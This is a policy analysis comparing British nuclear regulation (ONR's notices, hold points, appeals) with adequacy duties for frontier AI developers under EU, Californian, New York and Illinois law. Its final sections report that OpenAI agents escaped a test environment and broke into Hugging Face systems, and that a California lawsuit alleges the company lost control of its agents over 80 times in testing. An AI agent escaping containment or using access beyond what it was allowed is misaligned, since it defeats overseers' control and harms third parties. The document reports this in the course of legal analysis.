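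Other duties leave much less to argue about. ONR's *EDF complies with improvement notices* (2022) describes breaches at Hartlepool and Heysham 1, where EDF had left pressure equipment out of the documents that set out what the company must examine. An inspector could establish the omission by comparing the documents with the plant. ONR's *Improvement notice served at Heysham 1 power station* (2020) describes a notice served over shortfalls in the examination of a reactor pressure vessel, even though ONR judged that EDF had an adequate safety case for running the reactor.

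ONR often responds to breaches of licence conditions with a letter rather than a notice. After an event at Hartlepool, it concluded that EDF had failed to meet its licence conditions and sent an enforcement letter requiring a detailed improvement plan by 30 June 2024. That fits ONR's enforcement tables, which often indicate a letter for a breach of a goal-setting standard. A count of published notices therefore understates how often ONR enforces the conditions.

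The record gives reasonable support for enforcing broadly worded duties where the hazard is familiar and good practice is well established, as with a missing fire alarm. It gives much less support for compelling a company to accept the regulator's view on a difficult technical question, such as a disputed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An AI regulator would often need to do this.

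### Shutdowns, specifications and the problem of old rules

The licence conditions give ONR further powers. Under LC 31(1), it can direct a licensee to shut down "any plant, operation or process" on the site within a period it sets. The wording does not require a breach or even an immediate danger, although the power is intended for matters of major or immediate safety importance. A licensee could not defeat the direction simply by proving that its arrangements were adequate, because the power does not depend on their being inadequate.

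Regulators find it harder to stop work that the government needs. In 2024, after several incidents had strained safety controls, an explosive component was damaged at Aldermaston, where AWE works on Britain's nuclear weapons programme. ONR served an improvement notice and could also have stopped or limited the facility's activities. It judged that unduly limiting them would be disproportionate because the facility mattered to national security, so it supported extra safeguards and closer oversight instead. Regulators could be similarly reluctant to restrict a frontier developer whose models had become important to the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

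Specifications usually deal with less urgent matters. ONR can use them to call in parts of a company's arrangements for approval, fix an interval, or stop an activity at a certain point.

Specifications accumulate, however, and can remain in force decades after the reactor they concern has shut down. ONR issued many specifications and approvals while Britain's Magnox reactors, an early gas-cooled design, were generating electricity, and these requirements remained in force after the last reactor stopped in 2015. LC 1(3) allows ONR to "modify, revise or withdraw" an approval, direction or consent, but does not mention specifications, so ONR had no established way to withdraw them.

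ONR took legal advice and in 2021 introduced a template for withdrawing specifications one at a time. In 2024 Nuclear Restoration Services identified almost 100 old specifications and related approvals and asked ONR to remove them. ONR withdrew 98 across ten sites with a single letter, using its power under section 4(5) of the 1965 Act to vary or revoke licence conditions. It concluded that they no longer contributed to safety, and estimated that withdrawing them together had saved the company and ONR's inspectors hundreds of hours of work.

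The 98 included approvals, so there were fewer than 98 specifications. A separate decision in February 2025 shows the same problem with emergency plans. Several operators of former reactor and waste sites had to submit every amendment to their approved emergency plans, and ONR had to put each one through its full approval procedure. ONR (2025) proposed to withdraw the approvals and stop enforcing the related specifications unless it issued new ones.

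Specifications are useful because a company cannot easily claim that it did not understand them. But ONR needed years to remove rules about reactors that no longer ran, and an AI regulator's rules could become obsolete much sooner. It would be sensible to issue each specification with an expiry date.

### Permission as the stronger lever

A regulator that serves a notice has to identify a shortfall and state what the company did wrong. Permissioning shifts the burden to the company, which may not begin a stated activity until it has persuaded the regulator that the activity will be safe. A company can often carry on operating while it delays compliance with an improvement notice, but it cannot start an activity while it waits for permission.

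ONR can create a "hold point" by specifying under LC 22(4), notifying under LC 21(8) or directing under LC 22(5) that the licensee must not continue with an activity until ONR issues a formal consent. Breaking a hold point is much easier to prove than inadequate arrangements, because the main question is whether the licensee went ahead without consent.

ONR can also act through the licensee's own procedures, using what it calls "derived powers". For example, Sellafield Ltd asked ONR to agree to raise the feed rate to as much as 70 litres an hour on a line that turns highly radioactive liquid into glass. The company had placed the proposal in Category B under its arrangements for plant modifications. Categorising modifications lets ONR concentrate on the more significant ones, but relies on the company to categorise them honestly.

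The ageing graphite cores of EDF's advanced gas-cooled reactors show how much pressure permissioning can create. The graphite loses weight and cracks over time, which could make a reactor harder to control or shut down, and EDF cannot replace it. These reactors exist only in Britain, so there is little relevant good practice and EDF has to argue from first principles. In 2018 cracking at Hunterston B progressed faster than EDF had predicted. ONR found significant shortfalls in EDF's safety case, and EDF had to answer ONR's technical questions while the reactors were off-line. This gave EDF a strong commercial reason to produce better evidence quickly, without ONR having to prove an offence.

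This is a closer parallel to frontier AI than a leaking valve is, because both the company and the regulator had to make a judgement without a settled standard. A developer waiting for consent to release a model would be under similar commercial pressure, since it could lose customers with each week of delay.

A hold point on nuclear waste at Sellafield shows what a company must demonstrate before ONR will release the hold. The First Generation Magnox Storage Pond, an ageing open-air pond from the 1950s and 1960s, held about 1,150 skips (containers), 346 of which contained nuclear fuel. Hold Point 406 prevented Sellafield Ltd from moving the fuel-bearing skips to a newer store without ONR's permission.

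The new store did not meet national or international standards for spent fuel. ONR advised Sellafield Ltd on the safety and security of its proposal, and the company submitted an alternative that still fell short of some relevant good practice. ONR's specialists assessed the evidence, considered the danger of leaving the fuel in the pond, and concluded that Sellafield Ltd had reduced the risk so far as was reasonably practicable. ONR released the hold point during 2024/25. Its account does not give the date it imposed the hold point or the licence condition it used. The company had to strengthen its case, but it did not have to meet the full standard when the fuel would otherwise have stayed in a worse place.

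Permissioning also depends on how firmly the regulator uses it. In the same year, ONR allowed Devonport Royal Dockyard to dock two nuclear submarines before the dockyard had made its submissions. ONR was confident enough in the dockyard to let it decide when the work would be safe, and wanted to avoid delaying the project. Yet the dockyard was still under enhanced attention because of past weaknesses in its leadership and decision-making.

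Withholding permission also cannot deal with a hazard that already exists. In the 1970s the licensee at Sellafield found radioactive liquid leaking into the ground from a waste silo, and ONR's forerunner required it to remove most of the waste. ONR (2022) still considered the risk from the silo unacceptable, partly because the older sections might not withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake. By 2025 Sellafield Ltd was retrieving the waste, but far too slowly to empty the silo in good time. Shutting the facility down would have left the waste where it was, and no order could make up for the equipment that kept breaking down.

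## How often nuclear licensees contest enforcement

EDF accepted the Heysham 1 notice without argument, which seems to be normal. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) acknowledged on behalf of ONR that companies "don't often challenge our regulatory decisions", although ONR publishes the procedures for doing so. How a company can challenge a decision depends on which power ONR used, and some of the most drastic orders carry the weakest right of appeal.

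### Where a company can appeal

| Decision | Who hears the appeal | Time limit | What the appeal can achieve | Status of the order meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement notice | Employment tribunal | 21 days | Tribunal can cancel, confirm or change the notice | Suspended |
| Prohibition notice | Employment tribunal | 21 days | Tribunal can cancel, confirm or change the notice | In force unless the tribunal suspends it |
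| Fire enforcement notice (England and Wales) | Magistrates' court | 21 days | Court can cancel, confirm or change the notice | Suspended |
| Direction, specification, approval or consent under a licence condition | ONR | 21 working days | ONR checks whether it followed the right process | In force unless ONR suspends it |

Under the Energy Act 2013, appeals against notices from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) go to employment tribunals, which mostly hear disputes between workers and employers but also hear appeals against workplace safety notices. The tribunal considers the merits of the case and can replace the inspector's decision with its own. The deadline in an improvement notice cannot fall before the appeal period ends.

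A company that objects to a direction or specification has to start with ONR itself. Under ONR's *Decision Review and Appeals Process* (2023), the company can appeal only on the grounds that ONR did not follow its own procedures or the Regulators' Code, which sets out how British regulators should treat businesses. It cannot appeal just because it thinks ONR's specialists were wrong about the engineering. The reviewer may consider "other relevant factors", but may not change a decision that ONR reached by the correct process.

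ONR encourages the company to try informal talks before appealing formally. A director from another part of ONR hears the company's objections and any new evidence, and the company can then go to the Executive Director of Regulation. If that fails, it can write to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who discusses the case with both sides, can bring in outside experts, and should normally answer within 60 working days. The company has 21 working days from the original decision to appeal formally, and ONR does not promise to extend that deadline while informal talks continue.

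A company that wins a review may gain very little, because ONR has to correct the flaw in its process but can then make the same decision again. If it loses, the company pays for the review, including any experts. ONR can choose a reviewer from its own staff, as long as that person had no part in the decision. If the Chief Nuclear Inspector made the decision, a more junior director reviews it with the backing of the chair of ONR's board.

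It is unclear whether a company can appeal against an enforcement letter. ONR does not include letters in its list of decisions that can be appealed or in its list of those that cannot, although the second list does include "advice". This uncertainty matters less because ignoring a letter is not an offence, so a company that disagrees can wait for a notice and appeal against that.

After the internal process, the company can ask its MP to take the matter to a minister or to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, or it can apply for judicial review. Courts usually expect claimants to try other remedies first, but also to apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. A company that took all 21 working days to appeal and then waited 60 for an answer would be about 16 weeks past the original decision. Unless it had already filed a claim as a precaution, it would have to ask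 the court for more time or challenge the outcome of the review instead.

These arrangements protect companies best where they have least at stake. An independent tribunal can reconsider the whole question if ONR orders EDF to repair a light fitting, but no outside body can do that if ONR directs EDF to shut down a reactor. Under the same arrangements, an AI developer would have a full appeal over its incident log but not over an order to withdraw its main product.

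### What the record shows

The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports it issued nine improvement notices, one security direction and 33 enforcement letters in 2024/25. These figures come from an account of its response to incidents, so they may leave out some enforcement that followed routine inspections. Companies reported more than 1,000 incidents that year, and only 25 led to preliminary enquiries or an investigation.

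The account does not include the number of companies that appealed, and ONR does not appear to publish a count elsewhere. This does not mean that nobody has ever appealed. With so few notices, a long gap between appeals would not mean much. If companies appealed against one notice in 50, for example, nine notices a year would produce one appeal about every five or six years.

The public list of notices is also biased, because ONR usually publishes a notice only after the time for appealing has passed. Notices that a company overturned on appeal, or that ONR withdrew after a private argument, may therefore never appear.

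An appeal against an improvement notice can end without a ruling on what the law required, as two cases from outside the nuclear industry show. In March 2022 an HSE inspector served a notice on Alan Smith. Three months later, in Employment Tribunals' *Mr A Smith v A Stobart* (2022), the judge cancelled it with both sides' agreement. The judgment is a few lines long and gives no reasons. Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Petrofac Facilities Management Limited v Thomas McLeman* (2020) is just as short. Petrofac, an oil services company, had appealed against an improvement notice from a government inspector but then withdrew the appeal. Individual judgments like these cannot show how often companies appeal against HSE's notices or how often they win.

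ONR should publish the outcomes of internal reviews under its own procedure, but none appears to be publicly available. It may be that no company has taken an appeal through the formal stage, or that disputes end in the informal talks, which leave only a contact record. The best-known judicial review claims about nuclear power have come from opponents of new stations, such as the campaign group Together Against Sizewell C, rather than from licensees.

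Compliance is much better documented than challenges to enforcement. EDF complied with a notice served in February 2024, after a portable heater at Dungeness B gave an employee an electric shock (ONR, 2024). Sellafield Limited complied with a notice about a badly secured railway wagon that rolled about 60 metres and hit another one (ONR, *Sellafield Limited complies with improvement notice*, 2025). The Hinkley Point C licensee received a notice in May 2025 after a pin failed on a tower crane, and had complied by July (ONR, *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd complies with Improvement Notice*, 2025). The three companies took between two and six months to comply. These announcements show that large licensees often comply without a challenge, but they don't cover companies that contested enforcement.

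Companies have also pleaded guilty when ONR's investigations have ended in court.

| Defendant | What the case concerned | Plea | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield Ltd | Worker seriously burned at an electrical substation in 2020 | Guilty | £320,000 |
| Devonport Royal Dockyard and Kaefer | Scaffolder seriously injured in a fall on a Royal Navy ship | Guilty (both) | "Significant fines", in ONR's words |
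| Sellafield Ltd | Cyber security between 2019 and 2023 | Guilty | £332,500 |
| EDF | Scaffolder seriously injured by a two-tonne counterweight at Dungeness B | Guilty | £533,333 |
| Trillium Flow Services | Same accident at Dungeness B | Guilty | £100,000 |

Operations Engineer's *ONR reports Sellafield Ltd has complied with electrical safety improvement notice* covers the Sellafield case, in which a worker spent several weeks in hospital. ONR's annual reports cover Devonport and Dungeness B. The courts convicted EDF and Trillium under section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets out one of the Act's general duties, but neither company made the court decide what was reasonably practicable.

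Sellafield's cyber-security case is the most relevant to AI. The company admitted three offences in June 2024, and Westminster Magistrates' Court fined it that October and ordered it to pay £53,253 in costs. One offence was failing to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its computer network. The other two were failures to arrange annual security checks. ONR did not have to prove that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. It also did not have to rely on the word "adequate" alone, because Sellafield had broken its own approved security plan.

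A company that thinks it has a reasonable defence might still plead guilty to avoid the extra expense and publicity of a trial. Courts in England and Wales reduce the sentence by a third for a guilty plea at the first opportunity. EDF's fine is exactly £800,000 less a third, and Trillium's is exactly £150,000 less a third.

### Chevron's appeal over a corroded stairway

The leading case on appeals against safety notices comes from the offshore oil industry. In April 2013 HSE inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and decided that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to its helideck dangerous. They feared that somebody would fall through the metal, so they served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed and had the metalwork removed and tested. The results indicated that it had been strong enough that nobody had been at risk of falling through.

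The inspectors did not have those results when they served the notice, so the legal question was whether the tribunal could consider them. The tribunal decided that it could and cancelled the notice. HSE's inspector appealed to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, and lost.

That left Scottish and English law in conflict. In *Hague v Rotary Yorkshire* (2015), which concerned a prohibition notice served on an electrical contractor, the Court of Appeal in London had held that the tribunal should consider only facts that the inspector knew or ought to have known. A prohibition notice is meant to prevent injuries, and an inspector often has to decide quickly with incomplete information. On this view, later proof that there was no danger does not make the notice wrong. Chevron's test results would have counted only if the inspectors ought to have known what the tests showed.

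The Supreme Court unanimously preferred the Scottish approach in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd* (2018). Lady Black, who gave the judgment, reasoned that the tribunal is reviewing the notice rather than judging the inspector. It has to decide whether there was a risk when the inspector served the notice, and it may use any relevant evidence, whenever it came to light. The tribunal may therefore cancel a notice even if the inspector was right to act on what they knew. She did not think this would endanger anyone, because a prohibition notice usually takes effect at once and stays in force while the company gathers its evidence.

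Parliament gave companies the same kind of appeal against ONR's notices, so the Chevron ruling very probably applies to those appeals too. The ruling helps companies that can pay for good evidence. Chevron could afford to send its stairs to a laboratory, which a small firm might not be able to do, and to pay lawyers to defend its victory in two higher courts. The case ended almost five years after the inspection.

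A frontier developer would be well placed to use this ruling. It could keep a copy of the model and filters as they were when the inspector served the notice, run thousands of simulated attacks against them, and show the tribunal that nearly all failed. But the regulator could also bring later evidence. If somebody found a new way round the filters six months after the notice and it also worked on the preserved copy, that would help show that the risk had existed all along.

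Chevron's case was easier than most disputes over adequacy would be, because a laboratory can measure the strength of a metal panel and compare it with a British Standard. If a test showed that an AI developer's filters stop 99.9 per cent of attacks, the tribunal would still have to decide for itself whether that was adequate, or defer to the inspector's judgement.

### Why licensees seldom fight

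One explanation is that ONR and its licensees settle most disagreements before there is an order to appeal against. ONR normally escalates in steps, so the company has usually had a chance to argue about the facts and the remedy by the time a notice arrives. ONR has also tried to get both sides to speak more openly. At Sellafield, its "G6" approach focused on how regulators and companies behaved towards each other. Grant credits it with speeding up the clean-up there, but admits that it has run into difficulties on some other projects.

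An AI regulator whose inspectors had similar access could copy this, but the approach would still depend on the developer wanting to settle. A developer that had already decided to sue could use the early discussions to learn what evidence the inspectors had.

Licensees also need ONR's cooperation for years to come. In December 2024, EDF extended the planned lives of its four remaining gas-cooled power stations after asking ONR to review the technical issues. It also hopes to run Sizewell B until 2055 instead of 2035. ONR reports that in 2025/26 it lifted a hold point at Hartlepool after assessing a new safety case for the graphite, which allowed the reactors to run for longer. A defective light fitting at Hartlepool had burned a scaffolder's neck in February 2025, and EDF complied with the resulting notice by August, according to ONR's *EDF complies with improvement notice* (2025). Contesting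 the notice would have been badly timed, because EDF also needed ONR's agreement to run the same station for longer.

Companies could be deterred from challenging ONR even if it never threatened them. Grant writes that ONR is looking for ways to assure companies that a challenge "would not lead to unnecessary delay or negative outcomes". That suggests some of them fear it would, though it is not evidence that ONR has punished a company for objecting. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to find ways to build nuclear projects faster, reported that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" fosters "risk aversion and reluctance to challenge and debate". Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), attributes risk aversion to a system that punishes failure and cannot reward success.

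Dependence on future permissions is probably the explanation that would apply best to AI, but only if developers needed the regulator's consent to train or release models. A company that releases several models a year would need consent much more often than EDF needs permission to restart a reactor. If the regulator could only serve notices, a developer would have much less to lose by contesting one.

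A company that is afraid to object may accept excessive demands, so several reformers want more disputes. The Nuclear Industry Association has proposed a guide on how to challenge regulatory judgements. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* calls for a Nuclear Regulatory Tribunal, chaired by a High Court judge, that would settle within weeks any disputes between ONR and the companies building power stations. Fingleton's review recommended a Commission for Nuclear Regulation that would hear regulators and industry in public before deciding. The government has accepted that proposal, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. If these changes make objecting easier, the past record will become a poorer guide even to how nuclear companies behave.

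Public ownership explains only some of the restraint. When Sellafield Ltd pays a fine, money moves from one public body to another part of the state. A long court case between Sellafield and ONR would cost public money on both sides, so ministers would have good reason to stop it. But Trillium and Kaefer are private companies, and they pleaded guilty too. Private contractors at Hinkley Point C have also received many of ONR's recent notices, with no public sign of a campaign of appeals. Whatever restraint public ownership does produce would be missing for the leading American developers, whose shareholders would expect them to defend their own interests.

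Concern for its reputation could lead a company either to contest enforcement or to accept it. Nuclear operators rely on public trust, and few would want to argue in open court that a shock or a burn was not their fault. But a notice can also damage a company's reputation, especially if customers ask about its safety record before awarding a contract, so the company has a reason to get a bad notice cancelled even after fixing the problem. An AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals might settle quickly to reassure them. Another might contest because it expects its investors and users to admire it for standing up to a regulator they already dislike. It is hard to predict which response would be more common.

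Many of the cases are also too minor to be worth contesting. Securing railway wagons properly costs a company like Sellafield Ltd very little compared with its budget, and might prevent a worse accident. A company can challenge a more serious order, such as a direction to shut down a plant, only through ONR's internal process or judicial review, and neither is likely to overturn ONR's technical judgement. Some companies may not contest orders they disagree with because they expect to lose. An order against an AI developer could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the developer would find even a small chance of success worth the legal fees. A merits appeal would give it a better chance than nuclear licensees have now.

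The remaining explanation is that ONR's orders are usually right. Most of the published ones follow an accident or an obvious defect. Gordons' *Fire enforcement notices served on nuclear contractors* (2026) describes a building at Hinkley Point C that had too few emergency exits for the people working in it and combustible material piled in a staircase. A contractor would struggle to persuade any court that this was adequate. ONR also takes formal action in only a handful of cases a year, so it can pick those with strong evidence and deal with doubtful ones by letter. The guilty pleas fit this explanation, though defendants might also plead guilty to save money.

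An AI regulator could use the same strategy for its first few orders, starting with a developer that had ignored its own safety framework or failed to report a serious incident, where the facts would be fairly clear. But if its main job was to judge whether new models were safe enough, it would soon have to act in less clear cases. ONR's nearest equivalent was judging whether EDF's reactors were safe to run with cracked graphite, which it handled mainly by withholding permission. The published notices and pleas are therefore little guide to how a company would respond if ONR enforced the same kind of judgment with an improvement notice.

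## Adequacy duties that already bind AI developers

Frontier developers already have adequacy duties they could contest, even without licences like those for nuclear plants. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to reduce serious risks and keep the models adequately secure. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, but these mainly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. As of December 2026, the European and Californian laws were in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

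### What the four laws require

The most open-ended duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as ControlAI's proposed American licence. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (text from activeMind.legal).

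Only the cybersecurity duty contains the word "adequate". The duty to mitigate is at least as vague, because Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk or how much it must spend. British employers, by contrast, can stop under *Edwards* when a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. The explanatory text in *Recital 114* gives risk-management policies as one example of mitigation, but it doesn't set a level of safety either.

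Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This became important in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the models involved were unreleased. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has never put on the European market, and no court has ruled on this.

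California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies mainly to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Legislature's summary, such a company must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and secures its models. The company must also report critical safety incidents, although some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. It may not make false or misleading statements about its risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

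New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same framework and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that an earlier version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the amended version in March 2026.

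Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework (summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies one significant addition to the core template that the act shares with the other two states' laws. Starting in 2028, a large developer must also pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year.

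### Enforcers and penalties

| Law | Standard | Who judges compliance | Power to order a change or stop a release | Penalty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; "adequate" cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | Both | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | A court, in a case brought by the Attorney General | None under SB 53 itself | $1 million per violation |
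| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Department can make rules; no reported power to stop a release | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and keep to it, with an annual audit | A court, in a case brought by the Attorney General | None reported | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

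In New York, the new office and the Attorney General divide the work (Davis Polk), and the penalties include a further $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures (AI Law Wiki). In Illinois, the Attorney General is the only enforcer (Latham & Watkins).

The gap between the maximum European and American fines grows with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. California could fine the same company $1 million for each violation, so the state would have to prove hundreds of violations to reach a similar sum.

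New York's office may have more influence than its penalties alone would give it, because it can write rules. It could prescribe what a framework must contain, much as ONR's specifications do for licence conditions. A rule setting a minimum level of safety might go beyond the Act, which mostly covers plans and disclosure, and a developer would probably challenge it on that ground.

### Being safe enough and keeping to a plan

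A duty to follow a published plan is easier to enforce than a duty to be adequately safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. If the company releases a model without that test, California's Attorney General can prove the breach with the framework, the release date and the missing test results, and nobody has to decide whether the model was dangerous. If the company had run the test but released the model with weak filters, the Commission would have a harder job under Article 55, because it would have to show that stronger filters were necessary.

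The duty that is easier to enforce also demands less. Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty to cyber security offences after breaching a security plan that ONR had approved. In California, no official approves a developer's framework, so a company can write a modest one and comply fully. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear licensee needs ONR's agreement to alter approved arrangements.

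SB 53 sets a minimum for what a plan must cover. A framework that omitted a topic on the statutory list would not comply, and the California Legislature's analysis confirms that a company can be penalised for failing to publish a required document as well as for breaking its own framework. One of the required topics is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, so the company must explain how it judges adequacy, although the law leaves that judgement to the company.

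Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. "We will test before each release" is easy to enforce, but "we will test where appropriate" would leave the Attorney General arguing over what was appropriate. A cautious legal department will prefer the second wording. Customers, investors and the press may press for specific promises by comparing companies' frameworks, though it is hard to know how strongly.

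Illinois's audits should make hidden breaches easier to find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on what developers write about themselves to independent verification. An auditor who can see internal records may discover that a company skipped a promised test, which an outsider would probably never learn. But these are compliance audits, so auditors will probably check whether the company followed its framework rather than whether the framework was strict enough.

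### How the Code of Practice fills in Article 55

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives Article 55 much of its practical content. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The code makes some of the Article's open-ended terms much more precise. The Article requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", while the code gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In ONR's terms these deadlines are defined standards, and an inspector could check compliance by comparing dates.

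The cybersecurity duty is more open-ended. The code repeats the phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity" but applies it to the model's entire life cycle, and ASIS International notes that it covers insider risks and physical security as well as hacking. A signatory must also name the kinds of attacker its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. ONR similarly judges nuclear security against a set of postulated threats, but there the government decides how much risk to accept.

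The duty to mitigate risk is the vaguest. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. As in a nuclear safety case, the company has to make an argument that a regulator can examine. The Commission can ask why a company chose a particular threshold, but the code does not set a common one.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Article 55 lets a developer "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow the code and still have to argue that its safeguards were good enough, although the Commission would look unreasonable if it punished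 a company for doing what the code recommends.

A developer that did not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It has to explain what it does instead and why that is adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it may have to make this argument. In Britain, approved codes of practice put a similar burden on defendants.

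The AI Office seems to treat the code as a benchmark for non-signatories too. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A non-signatory could object that this makes a voluntary code compulsory. The objection would be stronger if the Commission insisted on the code's methods than if it only required an equal level of protection.

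### What the Commission can do and has done

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluations can take place before release. However, developers do not need the Commission's consent to release a model, so the Commission lacks the permissioning power that gives ONR much of its leverage.

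Before the Commission can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, its evaluation must also have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. ONR can direct a licensee to shut down a plant without meeting any such test. An AI developer can therefore contest whether the Commission has met its test before anyone decides what is adequate.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's powers therefore apply most clearly to newer models, which are usually more capable.

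The first formal step was a round of information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, in the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data.

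It is unclear how many companies had to answer safety questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports more than thirty recipients in total, but Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission has not named any of them.

It is also uncertain whether the requests were binding. Mondaq says such requests are generally legally binding, but that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", but they went to model developers. The Act allows fines for developers that fail to comply with an Article 91 request, so a company that declined to answer because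 of the title would be taking a risk.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier's statement was a warning rather than a formal step. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

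Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. No evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine under the new powers had become public by early December.

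Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. The Commission has asked companies questions and they have answered, but none has had to accept its view of what is adequate. The Commission has imposed large fines under other laws, such as the €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. The EU's courts can review those fines, as they could review any AI fine.

### SB 53 and the lawsuit against OpenAI

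No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first year. The closest thing to one came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". There is no public sign that the group filed a formal complaint.

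California acted after the Hugging Face attack, but under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

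The lawsuit is nevertheless a dispute about adequacy. The state alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

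The available remedies probably help explain why Bonta chose the older laws. Under SB 53 he could seek up to $1 million per violation, and would have to identify a breach of OpenAI's framework or of a disclosure duty. Under the older laws he is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from any misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also reports a claim for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

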